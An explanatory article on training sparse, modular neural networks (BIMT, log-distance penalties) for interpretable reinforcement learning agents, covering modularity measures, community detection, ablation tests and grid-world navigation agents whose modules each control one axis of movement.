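# Modular and Sparse Networks for Transparent Reinforcement Learning Agents, and What Their Wiring Can Show

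## Policy networks, weight graphs and the two meanings of modularity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Most modern agents choose their actions with a neural network, which consists of thousands or millions of learned numbers. An engineer cannot learn why the agent chose a particular action just by reading them. Some researchers have therefore changed the training so that the finished network has few connections (it is sparse) and those connections form clusters (it is modular). A person can draw such a network on a page. The drawing sometimes shows how the agent reaches its decisions, but experiments on agents and on other kinds of network have found cases where such a drawing is misleading.

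### A small agent and its network

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained an agent to reach a goal cell on a four-by-four grid with three moving obstacles. At each step the agent receives an observation, which gives the coordinates of the goal and the obstacles relative to itself. It then takes an action, moving left, right, up or down. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. An episode ends at the goal, at a collision or after 100 steps. The return is the total reward over an episode, so this agent's average return is its success rate.

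A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and a policy network is a neural network that serves as that rule. The grid agent's network has an input layer for the coordinates, two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and an output layer with one neuron per action. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activities in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This small network has 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights between its two hidden layers alone.

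To study the wiring, researchers turn the network into a weight graph. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats each neuron as a node and connects neurons in adjacent layers with edges whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. It leaves out neurons that have lost all their connections.

Converting a policy network into a weight graph discards the signs of the weights, the biases, the activation functions and any record of how active each neuron is in the situations the agent actually meets. Suppose one input measures how far the goal lies to the right, and it feeds the output neuron for "right". With a weight of +2 the agent tends to walk towards the goal, and with a weight of −2 it tends to walk away, yet both weights become an edge of strength 2. Similarly, a ReLU neuron with a large enough negative bias never becomes active,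 so its outgoing edges carry no signal, however strong they are in the graph. Filan and colleagues state that their definition of clusters uses only the learned weights and takes no account of the data or the activations.

### Sparsity, and modularity twice over

Sparsity is the share of a network's possible connections that are zero or removed. If 100 of the 1,024 weights between the hidden layers are nonzero, that layer is about 90% sparse.

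People use "modularity" for two properties. Structural modularity is the degree to which the weight graph splits into groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which different parts of the network do different jobs independently. A structurally modular grid agent might have neurons that fall into two such groups. A functionally modular one might have some neurons that handle left and right and others that handle up and down, so that a fault in one set leaves the other working. Soligo and colleagues' navigation agents came close to having both properties, but neither property guarantees the other.

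Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call the relationship between structural and functional modules "not clear", though they suspect that the two ought to correlate. They grouped the hidden neurons of simple networks into functional modules in two ways, by how the neurons respond to changes in the input and by how changes in the neurons affect the output. Different measures of the same type mostly agreed on the groups, but there was little agreement between the two types. So neurons that are grouped together by what they respond to can still differ in how they affect an agent's actions.

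### Measuring structural modularity

Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed a measure of how strongly a graph divides into groups. It goes by the name modularity, or Q, and Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, showed that the same formula works for graphs whose edges have strengths:

$$Q = \sum_{g}\left[\frac{W_g}{m} - \left(\frac{K_g}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

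The sum runs over the groups. Here $W_g$ is the total weight of the edges inside group $g$, and $m$ is the total edge weight in the whole graph. $K_g$ is the total weight of the edges at each node, added up over the nodes in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end. The fraction $K_g / 2m$ is the group's share of all edge ends, and its square is the share of edge weight expected inside the group if edges were placed at random while every node kept its total edge weight. Q is therefore the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected by chance.

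In a graph with two equal groups and 90% of the edge weight inside them, each group holds half of all the edge ends. A randomly placed edge would therefore have both ends in either given group with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Across the two groups, random placement would put 50% of the weight inside, so Q = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

The subtraction is needed because the inside share alone reaches its maximum of 1 when every node sits in a single group, which is no division at all, as Clauset, Newman and Moore point out in *Finding community structure in very large networks*. Q is zero in that case. By Newman's rule of thumb, values of about 0.3 or more usually indicate a good division, but raw values are hard to compare between graphs. Q can never exceed 0.5 for two equal groups but can reach 0.9 for ten. Ten equal groups with only half the edge weight inside them also score 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, the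 same as the much cleaner two-group graph. For this reason, *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) describes a normalised score, which places the raw Q relative to the average for random networks and an upper bound.

Neural networks bring a difficulty of their own. Multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten, divide its outgoing weights by ten, and the network computes exactly the same function. Filan and colleagues note that such rescaling can make a network easier to cluster without making it more modular "in any real sense". A six-neuron network is enough to see how far this can go:

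- There are two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, with no biases. Each input feeds its own hidden neuron, each hidden neuron feeds both outputs, and all six weights equal 1.
- Put one input, its hidden neuron and one output in each group. Four of the six units of weight lie inside the groups, so Q = 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17.
- Rescale both hidden neurons by ten. The input edges now have strength 10 and the output edges 0.1, about 99% of the weight lies inside the groups, and Q = 0.49.

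That is almost the highest score two groups can get, even though both outputs still depend equally on both inputs. When Filan and colleagues train networks to be clusterable, they prevent this by holding the overall size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights constant.

Newman's method assumes that no edge has negative strength, which is one reason to take the absolute values of the weights. Newman also warns that some edge strengths are unsuitable for finding communities. For example, air traffic between Los Angeles and Tokyo is heavy, but the cities are neither close nor alike. A large weight between two neurons raises the same doubt, because it shows that one can strongly affect the other but not that they do the same job.

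Q also applies to graphs that aren't built from weights. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes it on a network's weight matrix and on the correlations between its neurons' activities, and calls the results structural and functional modularity. The second result reflects what the neurons do while the network runs, but it does not measure functional modularity in the sense above, because neurons can be active together without depending on each other or performing the same function.

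### Searching for the groups

The formula scores a given division. Finding the division with the highest Q is computationally hard, so people use approximate methods. A popular one is the Louvain algorithm, from *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008). It starts with every node in its own group. It then takes each node in turn and moves it to the neighbouring group that raises Q most, if any does. It repeats these passes until no single move raises Q. Each group then becomes one node, the edges between any two groups become one edge with their combined weight, and the procedure runs again on the smaller graph. It stops when Q no longer rises. The result is a local maximum that depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes, although Blondel and colleagues saw little effect of the order on the final Q in preliminary tests.

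The division with the highest Q need not be the one a person would draw. Blondel and colleagues ran the algorithm on a ring of 30 clusters, each made of five fully interconnected nodes and joined to the next cluster by a single link. The first pass found the 30 clusters. The second merged them into 15 pairs because, by the formula, that raises Q from about 0.876 to about 0.888. In a neural network, the same effect could fuse two small modules that do separate things, though a researcher can still find the finer division in the intermediate passes. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2023), a retrospective by the method's inventors, remarks that people often treat community detection as a synonym for maximising Q, despite its limitations and the existence of alternatives. Filan and colleagues, for instance, use the normalised cut instead.

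### Why a picture needs an intervention

An edge in a weight graph shows that one neuron could influence another. Whether it does in practice, and whether that influence changes what the agent does, depends on things the graph leaves out. The direct way to find out is ablation (also called lesioning), which means disabling a neuron, connection or module and observing how behaviour changes. If a cluster in the grid agent handles vertical movement, disabling it should nearly eliminate "up" and "down" and leave "left" and "right" mostly unchanged. Disabling everything except the cluster instead tests whether the cluster is enough by itself.

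Neuroscientists hold such claims to a stricter standard, the double dissociation. Damage to one part must impair one function and spare another, and damage to a second part must do the reverse. Either result alone is weak evidence, because the impaired function might just be easier to disrupt.

How a neuron is ablated also matters. Setting its activity to zero is simple, but the neuron may almost never take that value, and then the rest of the network receives signals unlike any it received in training. Mean ablation substitutes the neuron's average activity, and counterfactual ablation substitutes its activity on a different, chosen input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all three methods on the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With every method, in each of four domains, removing neurons tied to that domain hurt accuracy more than removing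 neurons tied to another. Counterfactual ablation did the most damage, as expected, because it supplies misleading information, while the other methods only remove information. Researchers can also alter the weights themselves, as Soligo and colleagues did with the grid agents.

*Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that balance a pole on a moving cart, shows how much this can change the verdict. Some of the trained networks had clearly visible modules, including two "latent" modules through which a central controller could reach the actions. But when the controller's direct connections to the actions were cut, leaving only the path through the latent modules, returns fell to between 10 and 32, compared with 22.8 for a random policy. The latent modules affected how strongly the controller drove the actions, but they did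 not carry the policy.

### The case for modular networks

The hope that sparse networks will be easier to interpret is reasonable. Murdoch and colleagues, in *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), list sparsity among the properties that make a model easier to interpret, since a person has fewer non-zero parameters to examine. When modules emerged in Soligo and colleagues' networks, those networks had between 89% and 96.5% fewer parameters than networks from ordinary training. But Murdoch and colleagues add that sparsity helps if the underlying relationship depends on only a few signals, and that building in the right sparsity takes some understanding of the problem.

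A smaller network can still be tangled, but dividing it into modules may make it easier to understand. Filan and colleagues argue that people can inspect a system's modules one at a time and combine what they learn to understand the whole. *NeurCAM* (2024) uses a definition of modularity from Murdoch and colleagues that reflects the same idea, that a user can interpret a meaningful portion of the model's prediction process independently of the rest. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) say only that interpretability "may become much easier" if a network breaks down into modules, and their caution seems right. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers and small language models to form clusters that do not interact. They report that the resulting networks learned smaller and disjoint circuits,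 where a circuit is a subset of the network that reproduces its behaviour on one task. When they tried to divide networks trained without this method, they found only "highly enmeshed" clusters.

Soligo and colleagues argue that modules are a better unit than single neurons for explaining an agent's decisions. Large networks have too many neurons to examine one by one, and a single neuron rarely means much in isolation. A module that handles movement along one axis is closer in scale to the concepts people use to explain a decision. The researchers add that engineers could verify fairly independent modules separately, which would make formal safety checks simpler and failures easier to locate. Separate verification depends heavily on the modules really being independent, because a check on one module is of little use if another can override it through a connection that nobody thought important.

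### Tidy wiring, entangled computation

The rival expectation is that a network's weights can form clear groups even when its computation does not divide along the same lines. In the two-group graph with Q = 0.4, a tenth of the edge weight still runs between the groups. A single low-weight edge between them could carry the information that an obstacle is to the right, which can reverse the agent's choice.

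Long paths can also make it hard to infer a network's function from its weights. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, trained recurrent networks, in which hidden neurons feed back into one another over time, on tasks with a known modular solution. In the simplest task, the network had to average noisy inputs within each of four groups, but the weights between hidden neurons did not show four blocks. Across four tasks, the correlation between those weights and the ideal input-output pattern ranged from 0.03 to 0.24. When Sharma and colleagues added up the influence along all paths from inputs to outputs, with longer paths counting for less, the correlation was between 0.92 and 0.99. They also conclude that sparse weights need not mean sparse functional pathways, because a few strong connections can still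 produce dense routing over several steps.

The wiring did contain the answer, since the path measure uses only the weights, but it would be a mistake to read the wiring one edge at a time. The low correlations also do not rule out modules in some other arrangement of the hidden weights. Hidden neurons have no particular order, so a cell-by-cell comparison would miss blocks that did not line up with the inputs.

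The reverse mismatch is also possible, where a network has separate functions but no separate neurons for them. For example, one neuron's activity might be $a + b$ and another's $a - b$, where $a$ matters for one task and $b$ for another. Disabling either neuron would harm both tasks. But the sum of the two activities depends only on $a$ and the difference only on $b$, so removing one of these combinations could knock out one task and spare the other.

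Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found that recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks can separate two tasks across combinations of neurons even when groups of individual neurons barely separate them. They compared a task that requires a response opposite to a stimulus with one that requires picking the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with the tanh activation function, disabling the neurons most specialised for each task gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation, and searching for better groups of neurons raised it only to 0.08. When they allowed combinations of neurons, the index rose to 0.37 for a simple rotation and 0.47 for a more general linear transformation. In networks with the softplus activation function, groups of individual neurons were enough and scored 0.59. Researchers have to choose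 the two tasks in advance, so the method can confirm a division they already suspect but will not find the tasks by itself. Still, a community-detection algorithm that sorts neurons into groups could miss a division that lies in combinations of neurons.

A tidy drawing of a network's wiring suggests a hypothesis about how the agent works, and an untidy one does not rule out separable functions. For any such network, readers can ask what the researchers saw in the wiring and what independent test linked it to behaviour.

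## Small networks trained to keep their connections short

Soligo and colleagues trained their grid agent with a method first tested on problems much simpler than navigation. *Seeing is Believing*, by Liu and colleagues, introduced this method as Brain-Inspired Modular Training, or BIMT. It gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections. The idea comes from the brain, where a long fibre between two neurons uses energy, takes up space and delays the signal. Many of the test problems have a known structure, so a reader can compare a drawing of the trained network with the actual parts of the problem.

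### Positions, a penalty and swaps

BIMT first lays the network out on a plane. Each layer is a row of evenly spaced neurons, and neighbouring rows are a distance $y_*$ apart. If $x$ and $x'$ are the positions of two neurons along their rows, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the connection between them has length

$$d = A\,|x - x'| + y_*$$

where $A$ sets how much sideways distance counts. Training then minimises

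$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left(\sum d\,|w| + \sum y_*\,|b|\right)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, the sums run over all weights $w$ and biases $b$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $A$ is zero, all connections are equally long and the formula reduces to L1 regularisation, a standard penalty on the absolute size of each weight that pushes many weights towards zero. In some of the experiments, $A$ was 2 and $y_*$ was 0.1. The penalty then multiplied the size of a weight by 0.1 if it connected two neurons directly in line, and by 2.1 if it stretched across the full width of the network.

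The third step is to swap neurons within a layer. Ordinary training changes all the weights by small amounts, which can shrink a long connection but can't easily move a useful neuron to a better place. It would have to dismantle the neuron in one position and rebuild it in another, and the error would rise in between. So every 200 training steps, BIMT ranks the neurons in each layer by the total absolute weight of their connections. It then swaps each of the top few with whichever neuron in the same layer reduces the connection cost most, if any swap reduces it.

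A swapped neuron keeps all its incoming and outgoing weights. Suppose the left input feeds only the right hidden neuron and the right input feeds only the left one, so their lines cross in a drawing of the network. Swapping the two hidden neurons straightens the lines but doesn't change the function the network computes, because the next layer still adds up the same numbers, in a different order.

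Ordinary penalties also don't depend on the order of the neurons, because they add up the sizes of the weights. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. It can be only part of the reason, because modularity Q doesn't depend on position either. Shuffling the neurons of a modular network would tangle its drawing but leave Q unchanged. A swap by itself only tidies the drawing. It affects the weights later by changing the penalty on each connection, and Soligo and colleagues note that this lets the network keep important weights with a smaller penalty.

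Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on a small problem, computing $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$ from four inputs. The full method gave the simplest diagram, with two parallel modules, and a lower error than L1 alone. But when they deleted weights starting with the smallest, the distance penalty without swaps did as well as the full method, so in this example swapping helped more with readability than with compression.

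### Formulas with known parts

The clearest successes are three formulas, each with a different kind of structure:

- **Independent parts.** One output is $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and the other is $(x_1 + x_3)^3$. The trained network split into two separate modules, each connected to the right pair of inputs.
- **Shared parts.** The outputs are $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$. One hidden layer ended up with only three active neurons, which corresponded to the three squares.
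- **Composed parts.** The output is $\sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_3 - x_4)^2}$. One layer kept a single active neuron, and its activity closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

The journal version of the paper gives averages over five random seeds (training runs that start from different random weights). The error reported below for the formulas is the test loss.

| Task | Error or accuracy: no penalty | L1 | BIMT | Q: no penalty | L1 | BIMT |
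|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Shared parts | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Composed parts | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Liu and colleagues say the method reduces performance modestly or not at all. But compared with training without the penalty, the squared error rose about sevenfold on the shared formula and elevenfold on the composed one. The error is still small in absolute terms. On the composed formula, whose output runs from 0 to about 2.8, the typical error went from 0.011 to 0.036. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, the first version of the paper reported 98.5% accuracy without the method and 98.0% with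 it. The gap in the five-seed results is smaller and within the variation between seeds.

The Q columns suggest that much of the increase in Q came from sparsity. On the shared formula, L1 alone raised Q from 0.15 to 0.46 with almost no increase in error, and BIMT added less than 0.1 while making the error much larger. On MNIST, however, L1 barely raised Q, and BIMT more than doubled it to 0.24, which is still below the 0.3 that Newman takes as a sign of a good division.

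With so few weights left, the researchers could write some of the networks out as formulas. One network computed a square as

$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the network's activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU. This gives 0.98 at $x = 1$ and 0.83 at $x = -1$, so it is a rough square, but a reader can check it by hand. An explanation at this level goes well beyond naming a module.

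A drawing of a network can show how many neurons are active without showing what they represent, as another task illustrates. The network had to combine two reorderings of four objects, of which there are 24. Mathematicians can represent each reordering by a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries, and the trained network had exactly nine active input neurons. Liu and colleagues describe this as exact agreement with the theory. They then searched for a linear conversion between the matrix entries and the neurons' values. The best they found had an error of 0.56, where 0 would be a perfect match, and all 100 random starting points gave the same result. So the network was not using a simple recoding of the nine matrix entries, although one neuron marked whether a reordering was odd or even and others picked out recognisable subsets.

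### Three modules that add numbers

Liu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 is 11. They trained the network on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Each number enters as 32 learned values, called its embedding. The trained network was right every time, while guessing would be right about 1.7% of the time.

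The network's diagram looks like a tree with three roots, A, B and C. Each root is a separate module that starts from a few of the embedding values. When the researchers plotted the values that feed A, the 59 numbers formed a ring. The values for B formed another ring, and those for C formed a bow tie in three dimensions. Earlier work had found rings in ordinary networks, but only after statistical processing. Here the rings appeared directly in the values of individual neurons, probably because the penalty also applied to the embeddings.

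The rings fit what other researchers have found in ordinary networks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes a separate circuit for each frequency. A circuit with frequency $f$ represents the number $a$ as the point $(\cos(2\pi fa/n), \sin(2\pi fa/n))$ on a circle, where $n$ is the number of hours on the clock.

The drawing showed which neurons mattered, that they formed three branches, and where to look for the rings. It did not show what each branch contributes to the answer. The branches might be spare copies of each other, in which case removing one should do little harm. Each might handle its own share of the pairs, in which case the losses from removing each branch in turn should add up to 100 percentage points. Or the network might need to combine the branches for most answers.

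Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without module A, 29.33% without B, and 33.67% without C, so none of the modules is redundant. The three losses add up to about 222 points, so an average pair fails in 2.2 of the three removals. This rules out a simple division of the pairs among the modules, which only the ablation could show.

Liu and colleagues infer that the modules vote, "similar to majority voting for error correction". There is strong evidence that the modules cooperate, but a majority vote is an odd description of how they do it. If three modules were each usually right and one was removed, the other two should still produce the right answer. Instead, removing one module made most answers wrong. The result looks more like a sum of partial scores, in which no single module is decisive.

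A small calculation shows why such a sum would help. Suppose a module scores each candidate answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct one, at some frequency:

- With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994.
- Adding a module with frequency 8 makes it 2 against 1.68.
- Adding a third with frequency 20 makes it 3 against 2.17.

The lead grows from 0.006 to 0.83 because answers that are close together at one frequency are far apart at another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) analyses such sums for randomly chosen frequencies and uses about $\log n$ of them, which is roughly four for a 59-hour clock. With perfect cosines, the correct answer would still win after a module is removed, but by a smaller margin. The drop in the trained network therefore suggests its modules are noisy or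 unequal in strength.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that each neuron's contribution in an ordinary network peaks at the correct sum but also includes noise that depends on the two input numbers. Much of this noise cancels across many neurons with varied frequencies and phases, but they prove that in an idealised network some remains, as smaller false peaks at twice each input number. They too call this process majority voting, although the mechanism they describe adds up graded scores.

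In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable removal experiment on ordinary networks that add numbers on a 31-hour clock. Accuracy was 83% after they removed the two strongest of 15 frequencies from the input, 44% after they removed the four strongest, and 19% after they removed the six strongest. Removing four frequencies at random left accuracy at 83%. This gradual decline would be expected if the network adds up evidence from several frequencies and relies on some more than others.

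Sager and colleagues' main result shows why the size of a circuit should not be overinterpreted. They changed how training distributed updates among neurons, which spread the computation over an effective 254 of the 256 neurons in a layer instead of 154. Test accuracy fell by about two points, but the algorithm stayed the same. Drawings of two networks can therefore look quite different even when the networks solve the problem in the same way.

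BIMT's network diagrams also vary. When Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the starting weights, the later part of the network was quite different, although the modules were mostly in the same places. Other seeds produced different trees. The number of modules was usually odd, which the researchers take as support for voting, since an odd number avoids ties. This is weak evidence if the modules add graded scores, because ties would then be rare whether the number was odd or even.

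### Do tidy networks make circuits easier to find?

If BIMT separates a network's functions, automatic tools should find its circuits more easily. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested this with five networks trained on MNIST. One had no penalty, one had an L1 penalty, and three combined L1 with a distance penalty, neuron swaps or both.

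The search used activation patching, in which a researcher copies a neuron's activity from one run of the network into another. To look for neurons that detect circles, Nainani ran the network on an 8 and on a 3. The program copied one neuron's activity at a time from the run on the 8 into the run on the 3 and measured how far this moved the output towards the output for the 8. The circuit consisted of the most influential neurons in each layer. A second search used pairs such as 4 and 9 to look for neurons that detect straight lines.

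The output difference below is the gap between the circuit's output scores and the full network's, so lower is better. Sparsity is the share of connections missing from the circle circuit.

| Training | Output difference, circles | Output difference, lines | Search time, circles | Search time, lines | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 s | 86.5 s | 86.4% |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 s | 86.1 s | 95.5% |
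| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 94.8 s | 86.9 s | 96.3% |
| L1 with distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 94.3 s | 86.5 s | 98.2% |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 s | 84.5 s | 98.6% |

BIMT came first on every measure, and Nainani concludes that it "significantly improves" circuit discovery, but the search was only about 2% faster than with no penalty. L1 produced most of the fall in output difference, and on straight lines BIMT's lead over L1 was far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The lead on circles was clearer, but the circle circuits from the two networks had similar accuracy at telling 3s from 8s (97.0% and 96.1%). Output difference is also calculated from raw output scores, so a network would look better if its scores were simply smaller.

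Nainani estimated the uncertainty by drawing 50 samples of 500 images, but trained only one network of each kind. The intervals therefore leave out variation between training runs, which matters for a method this sensitive to its starting weights. The label "circle detection" is also a guess, because an 8 differs from a 3 in more ways than its closed loops. Swapping also raised memory use during training by about half and made training much slower.

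### Later versions and alternatives

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied BIMT to a recurrent network that learned 20 simple cognitive tasks. They placed its 400 hidden neurons on a square grid and grouped the important ones by how their activity varied from task to task, without using the wiring. Neurons from the same group ended up close together. The researchers shuffled the important neurons' positions 10,000 times and found that the BIMT network was significantly more clustered than the shuffled versions. Networks trained with L1 or no penalty were not, as expected, since nothing in their training gives position a meaning. The pattern also held on a harder set of 84 tasks. This is better evidence than a tidy picture, because the researchers grouped the neurons by activity, while training determined their positions. But the groups reflect what the neurons respond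 to, and Lange and colleagues found that such groups often differ from groups based on effects on the output.

*KAN 2.0* (2024) reuses the swapping step to expose modules in ordinary networks and in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Swapping revealed the modules in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on both test tasks, but in ordinary networks on only one. Soligo and colleagues later applied the penalty and the swaps to reinforcement learning agents.

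Networks may not need a spatial layout to become modular. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute four unrelated functions of four inputs. They added random noise to each neuron, and four clean clusters appeared when the noise grew with the neuron's activity, but none appeared when the noise had a constant size. They show mathematically that constant noise acts like a penalty on squared weights, which is no larger when a layer mixes several signals than when it keeps them apart. Noise that grows with activity acts like a penalty on each squared outgoing weight multiplied by the neuron's activity. This explains why ordinary training may fail to separate functions in the first place, which neuron order cannot explain. Stronger noise made the modules clearer but the predictions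 worse, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also uses no positions and makes modules compete for use during training. The modules specialised in different classes of input with no loss of accuracy, but the paper calls this "not enough to claim full-network modular computation or complete circuit recovery".

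## Navigation agents that split into one module per axis

Liu and colleagues mostly tested their penalty for long connections on problems that have a correct answer for every input. Training an agent is harder because it gets no correct answers, only a reward that may arrive many steps after the action that earned it, and its own choices determine which situations it faces next. Soligo and colleagues applied the penalty to agents, first in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) and then in the longer conference paper. Their networks split into modules that each control movement along one axis of a grid. The researchers wrote an algorithm to find the modules, then disabled them one at a time to see how the agent's behaviour changed.

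### Three grid worlds

The three tasks are versions of MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds for testing agents. In the first, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding three moving balls. In the second, it must go to the correct key. The third is the obstacle task in a three-dimensional grid, which adds an axis of movement.

The agent receives symbolic observations, which are numbers with a fixed meaning, rather than an image of the grid. On the first task it receives eight, two for the goal and two for each ball, and the whole network has 1,476 weights and biases.

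The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. After an agent has acted for a while, PPO compares how well each action turned out with how well the agent was predicted to do, and makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely. It limits how far a single update can change the policy, because a big change after a few lucky episodes can ruin an agent that was doing well.

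Soligo and colleagues add the connection penalty and BIMT's neuron swaps to this process. Most weights shrink towards zero while the agent learns. The researchers then prune the network by deleting the negligible weights, and fine-tune the rest so that the agent can regain any performance lost.

### A penalty that spares strong connections

BIMT multiplies the absolute size of each weight by the length of the connection. Soligo and colleagues keep the length but apply a logarithm to the size. The difference is easiest to see with a simple curve of this kind, $\log(1 + |w|)$, for two connections of equal length:

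- **Shrinking.** Under L1, the pressure on a weight is the same whatever its size. Under the logarithm it is $1/(1 + |w|)$, which is 0.91 for a weight of 0.1 but only 0.2 for a weight of 4. Weak connections therefore feel most of the pressure, and strong ones can stay strong.
- **Sharing.** L1 charges 2 for a single weight of 2 and also 2 for a pair of weights of 1. The logarithm charges 1.10 for the single weight and 1.39 for the pair, so it favours putting the signal through one connection.

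Both effects should produce a cleaner drawing, with a few strong lines in place of many faint ones. The first effect may also change how well the agent plays. PPO agents with a short list of actions usually turn their output scores into probabilities, and the gap between two scores determines how strongly the agent prefers one action to the other. With two actions and a gap of 4, the agent takes the higher-scoring one 98% of the time. If the penalty shrinks the gap to 2, that falls to 88%. A penalty that keeps shrinking large weights can therefore make an agent more random even when it has learned the right preferences.

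The logarithm also has a drawback. It pushes small weights toward zero most strongly, so a connection that would have become useful later can vanish early in training. Which connections survive may therefore depend partly on chance.

As the researchers strengthened the penalty, structurally independent modules appeared on all three tasks. Their project page shows the networks as graphs in which a visitor can select a neuron and trace its connections.

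### Why ordinary community detection goes wrong

A person can see the modules in these drawings, but people often see patterns that aren't there, and Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that reading networks by eye "risks subjectivity". They wanted an algorithm to find the modules instead. The Louvain algorithm was an obvious starting point, but it looks for groups with many internal connections, and neurons in the same layer of a layered network are never directly connected, even when they do the same job.

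Maximising modularity Q can also split a working pathway in half. For example, a network might consist of two separate chains, each running from an input through two hidden neurons to an output, with connection strengths of 3, 1 and 3. The natural division is into two modules, one per chain. But Q is 0.50 for that division and 0.61 if each chain is cut at its weak middle connection, so an algorithm that maximises Q would divide the network into four groups. Each half is useless alone, because the input can affect the output only through the middle connection.

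Soligo and colleagues changed the procedure in several ways. Their algorithm assigns the input neurons to modules last. This makes sense because one input can serve several modules. On the key task, for instance, any input that identifies the correct key would matter for movement in every direction. Placing such an input at the start could pull together two otherwise separate groups.

The algorithm then merges groups to improve two scores. The first is isolation:

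$$I_g = \frac{W_g}{W_g + B_g}$$

Here $W_g$ is the total weight of the connections inside group $g$, and $B_g$ is the total weight of the connections that cross its boundary. Half a chain has 3 units of weight inside and 1 crossing the boundary, so its isolation is 3/4 = 0.75. A whole chain has 7 units inside and none crossing, so its isolation is 1.

Isolation can't be the only score, because a single group that contains the entire network also has an isolation of 1. The researchers therefore added a second score, correlation alignment. They run the agent, record each neuron's activity, and group the neurons whose activities rise and fall together. Then they compare these groups with the groups from the weights.

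The comparison uses the Adjusted Rand Index, a standard measure of how well two groupings agree. It is based on the share of all neuron pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

If the two inputs in the example vary independently, the activity of the neurons will usually separate the two chains. The scores are then as follows, treating inputs like any other neuron for simplicity:

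| Division | Q | Isolation | Alignment | Isolation + alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four half-chains | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 1.11 |
| Two whole chains | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One group | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The sum picks out the two chains, which neither Q nor isolation could do.

High isolation and alignment scores on an agent's network would show that the algorithm works as intended, but they would be weak evidence that the modules are real. The algorithm merges groups to raise these two scores, so they should be expected to rise. The alignment of the groups before merging would be a fairer measure, since merging has not yet affected it.

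Alignment also depends partly on the wiring. In a very sparse network, a neuron with one strong input will nearly always be active in step with that input, so the correlation adds something new only when it disagrees with the weights. In that case, grouping the neurons by their wiring would give different groups from grouping them by their activity. Neither grouping would necessarily be right, since correlations also depend on which situations the agent happens to visit.

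### Switching off a direction

Interfering with the modules gives better evidence. Soligo and colleagues set all of a module's weights to a large negative number and let the agent play. This saturates the module, pushing its neurons to an extreme where they no longer respond sensibly to the observation. The agent then moved along the matching axis significantly less often.

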